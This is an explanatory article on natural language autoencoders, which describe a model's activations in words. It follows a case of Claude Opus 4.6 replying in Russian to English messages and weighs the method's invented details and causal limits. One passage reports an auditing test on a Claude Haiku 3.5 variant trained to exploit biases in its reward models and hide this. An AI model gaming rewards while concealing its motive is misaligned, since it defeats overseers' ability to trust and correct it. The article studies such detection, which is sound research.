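Here h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8, up from a typical 0.3 to 0.4 before reinforcement learning. The reconstructions therefore miss 20% to 40% of the variation, and each autoencoder covers only one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model.

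### From a Russian reply to the training data

Anthropic first described the case in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's testing. One of the messages came from a distressed person who was awake at night, drinking vodka and worrying about a parent. The message was entirely in English, but an early version of the model replied in Russian.

"Vodka" was the obvious suspect, but the descriptions mentioned Russian before that word appeared. At the word "next", early in the first sentence, the description included the phrase "the text opens with Russian". At "sitting", a few words later, it mentioned "a user message in broken English, likely translated from Russian". The model reads from left to right, so "vodka" can't have influenced the activations at either word. (The system card calls the tool an activation oracle, but this one wrote free descriptions instead of answering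 questions.)

A sparse feature for Russia, which raises the logits of words such as "Moscow", was also active at "next". This is a useful check against text inversion, since the verbalizer might have recovered the words from the activation and then inferred something about the writer from them. Anthropic had also trained the verbalizer from an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6, which may already have had the same habit as the model under study. A sparse feature is a much simpler computation on the activation, so it is less able to add an inference of this kind.

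Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the model still replied in Russian when they replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The Russian reply therefore didn't depend on the word "vodka", though the word may still have made it more likely. The model switched languages only some of the time, so measuring the word's influence would require many replies to each version.

The researchers then examined five transcripts, one for each of the five languages, and searched the descriptions for language names. In every transcript, the language of the eventual reply appeared persistently, long before the model wrote anything in it. Mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the verbalizer wasn't naming foreign languages at random. However, all five transcripts ended with the model switching languages. Descriptions of similar messages that received English replies would show how often a foreign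 language appears in the activations without affecting the answer.

Because the languages appeared so early and persistently, the researchers suspected a fault in the fine-tuning data, the example conversations that teach a model how to respond. They guessed that some prompts had been translated into English while the replies had stayed in the original language, and they later found training examples like this.

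### What the faulty examples could have taught

Such examples would reward a model for detecting a writer's original language. Most English prompts in training have English replies, but a translated prompt may carry traces of Russian. A model that notices these traces can better predict when a Russian reply will follow. By Bayes' rule,

odds of a Russian reply given a cue = odds without the cue × how many times as common the cue is in the faulty prompts

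In an invented example, one English prompt in 1,000 has a Russian reply, so the odds of a Russian reply are 1 to 999. If a phrase is 200 times as common in prompts with Russian replies as in the others, its presence raises the odds to 200 to 999, a probability of about 17%. A second, independent cue of the same strength would raise the probability to 98%. Cues that mean almost nothing to an ordinary reader could therefore decide the language of the reply.

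Models can do this kind of detection, since Llama 3.1 could identify learners' native languages from traces in their English. But this case is unusual because the faulty examples tie the reply directly to the language behind the prompt. Ordinary training has no equally simple rule linking a misspelling of "interest" to a piggy-bank story.

Anthropic's accounts differ in how strongly they claim causation. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, says that the method helped researchers discover the training data that "caused" the language switching. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say only that the data corroborated their hypothesis. The direct test would be to train the model twice from the same starting point, once with and once without the faulty examples, and compare how often each version switches languages.

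A test that needs less compute would compare snapshots of the model from before and after it saw those examples. The same autoencoder might work on both snapshots. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested four models and found that an autoencoder still works on lightly fine-tuned versions of its original model. Reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model. If "Russian" appeared in the activations only after the model had seen the faulty examples, the evidence for a link to the data would be much stronger.

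Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the method on a model whose behaviour had a known cause. Other researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about biases in the systems that score models during training, then taught it to exploit those biases and hide this. Automated auditors with access to the autoencoder, but not to the training data, uncovered the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, according to Anthropic's summary. Without the autoencoder, they succeeded less than 3% of the time. The method can therefore help trace a behaviour to its source in training, though it usually failed in this test.

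### The writer, the text or the reply

"Russian" in the activations could refer to the user's native language, the original language of the text or the language of the coming reply. Only the first is a hidden user attribute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the descriptions as showing that the model had become fixated on the user's supposed native language. Their count across five transcripts can't confirm this, because it records only which language each description mentions, not whether that language is attributed to the user, the text or the reply. The phrase about broken English translated from Russian could also be a judgement about the text.

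Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that good reconstruction can't settle such questions. A description only has to identify the activation, and it can do this while giving a false account of what the activation does. They imagine a description which says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and represents the model's decision to soften bad news. Mentioning those words may be enough to rebuild the activation, without testing the claim about softening bad news. Similarly, the descriptions "the user is Russian" and "the reply will be in Russian" might produce almost equally good reconstructions.

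An intervention can test more than reconstruction does. In another case, the descriptions suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to end a rhyming couplet with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit-related words in the description to mouse-related ones and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then steered the model with the difference:

steering vector = reconstruction of edited description − reconstruction of original description

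The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. Changing "Russian" to "Spanish" in the same way would test whether the representation controls the language of the reply.

Another experiment would be needed to tell whether the "Russian" representation describes the user or the language of the reply. An experimenter could tell the model to answer in English and then ask for something that depends on the user's background, such as a recipe from home. If the model suggested borscht, and steering away from "Russian" removed the suggestion, the representation would be acting as an estimate of the user's background.

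The case is even weaker evidence about which surface features matter. "Next" is the sixth word of the message, so unless other text came before the message, the model had processed only six words, all correctly spelled, with normal capitalization and no slang. The swearing, trailing dots and internet slang come later, so they can't have started the Russian representation, though they may have strengthened it. The opening also isn't broken English, although it mentions the parent without "my". That could be a faint trace of Russian, but native English speakers often do the same.

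Minimal pairs could narrow this down. An experimenter could add "my", change the parent to a flatmate, or paraphrase the opening while keeping its subject, then measure the activity of the Russia feature and the share of Russian replies. The swap from "vodka" to "champagne" is also a minimal edit, but it changes the content of the message rather than a surface feature.

### Invented details

The description "the text opens with Russian" was false, because the message opened in English. Errors like this are the method's main weakness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions contained false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly the same throughout training. For example, a description of the rabbit couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt.

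Broad themes were more reliable than specific details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description got the subject right but named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims were more likely to be true if they had already appeared in the descriptions of nearby tokens. The researchers therefore recommend looking for recurring themes and checking them with other methods. The Russian theme recurred, and the sparse feature, the champagne edit and the search of the training data supported it.

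These reliability figures cover only claims that researchers could check against the input text, which excludes claims about what the model believes. Repetition also can't rule out a consistent error, as with repeated answers from a decoder.

Training doesn't remove the invented details, because a false claim can still help the reconstructor. Naming the wrong king from the right dynasty may bring ĥ closer to h than naming no king. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims, the error increased more for true claims than for false ones, and more for related false claims than for unrelated ones. Both patterns were too noisy to identify which claims in any single description were true.

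Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much the reconstruction depends on specific claims. The test reverses or replaces one claim in a description and records the change in the reconstruction score:

grounding = score with original claim − score with altered claim

The score is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. A publicly released autoencoder for Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.84 overall, but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims had a grounding above 0.05. The 2% figure is a lower bound, because a similar test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing the descriptions hardly affected the score, while hiding their content words destroyed it. Dingeto concludes that the score depends on the gist of a description rather than its details. A language that recurs throughout a message is closer to gist, so the 2% figure isn't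 strong evidence against the Russian finding.

Dingeto also found private codes in small artificial models where the true content of every activation was known. The verbalizer used false wording that its own reconstructor had learned to interpret but that an independently trained reconstructor largely could not interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of this in the Claude autoencoders, where paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their passages or translating them into French only slightly lowered the fraction of variance explained.

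Rewarding accuracy directly can reduce the number of false claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a reward from a judge model that compared each description with the source text and several possible continuations. Adding this reward for the last 50 steps of training made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but using a similar reward throughout training made them vague. For a notice about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary autoencoder wrongly mentioned UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The autoencoder trained with the reward throughout produced "likely university setting", which is true but much less informative.

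### Can the descriptions reveal a native language?

Bazzani and Mossing also tested the kind of inference that the Russian case seems to involve. They used 849 English essays by writers with nine native languages, after removing any that stated or directly implied the language. Qwen3 8B had to name each writer's native language, either from the essay or from descriptions of its own activations at several points in the essay. They tried 32 wordings of the question for this attribute and two others, the age of bloggers and the period of old books. The model did better with the descriptions for almost every wording.

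The activations therefore seem to contain information about the writer that the model doesn't output when prompted for it. But the verbalizer is a trained copy of Qwen, so it may have contributed some of the inference. The essays' subject matter might also have given clues unrelated to grammar or spelling. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so descriptions can add less when the reader is a stronger model.

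Age was harder to identify. Scores on bloggers' ages stopped improving after 100 of 500 training steps, and none of the researchers' changes to the method helped. The researchers suggest that Qwen's activations may contain little information about age. Even Claude Opus 4.8 was worse at identifying age than native language.

### Can they reveal a cause?

Finding "Russian" in an activation does not establish what put it there. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools that read activations help identify causes. They collected unexpected behaviours from ordinary conversations, then edited the prompts to see which edits changed the behaviour, sampling 30 responses to each version.

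In one example, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range of outputs for a short computer function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", which suggested a range that the code didn't produce. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b" without changing the calculation, the model made the error in only 1 of 30 responses.

Claude Opus 4.8 then received a conversation and a proposed edit, and had to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as effective if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the change was at most 15. Claude predicted no better with access to a natural language autoencoder, sparse features or a question-answering decoder than it did by reading the conversation alone. This held for both models studied, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 8B.

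The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but for effective edits they explicitly stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases. In the Russian case, too, a description may mention Russian and broken English without showing whether any feature of the English led to the reply.

The main results exclude cases in which small changes of wording shifted the answer for no apparent reason, and some effects of surface features could be such cases. Including these cases didn't change the overall conclusion. The tools also weren't allowed to change anything in the model, so the test isn't evidence against activation patching or steering.

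Karvonen and colleagues also question how much the autoencoder contributed to the language-switching investigation. They described the behaviour to Claude Opus without mentioning the cause, and it could guess the fault in the training data. The same was true of the three other published cases they examined. A cause is easier to guess when someone who knows it has chosen which facts to include, so the test may understate how hard the original investigation was. But if the behaviour alone was enough to suggest the faulty data, the activations mainly provided evidence that the model represented Russian before it reached "vodka".
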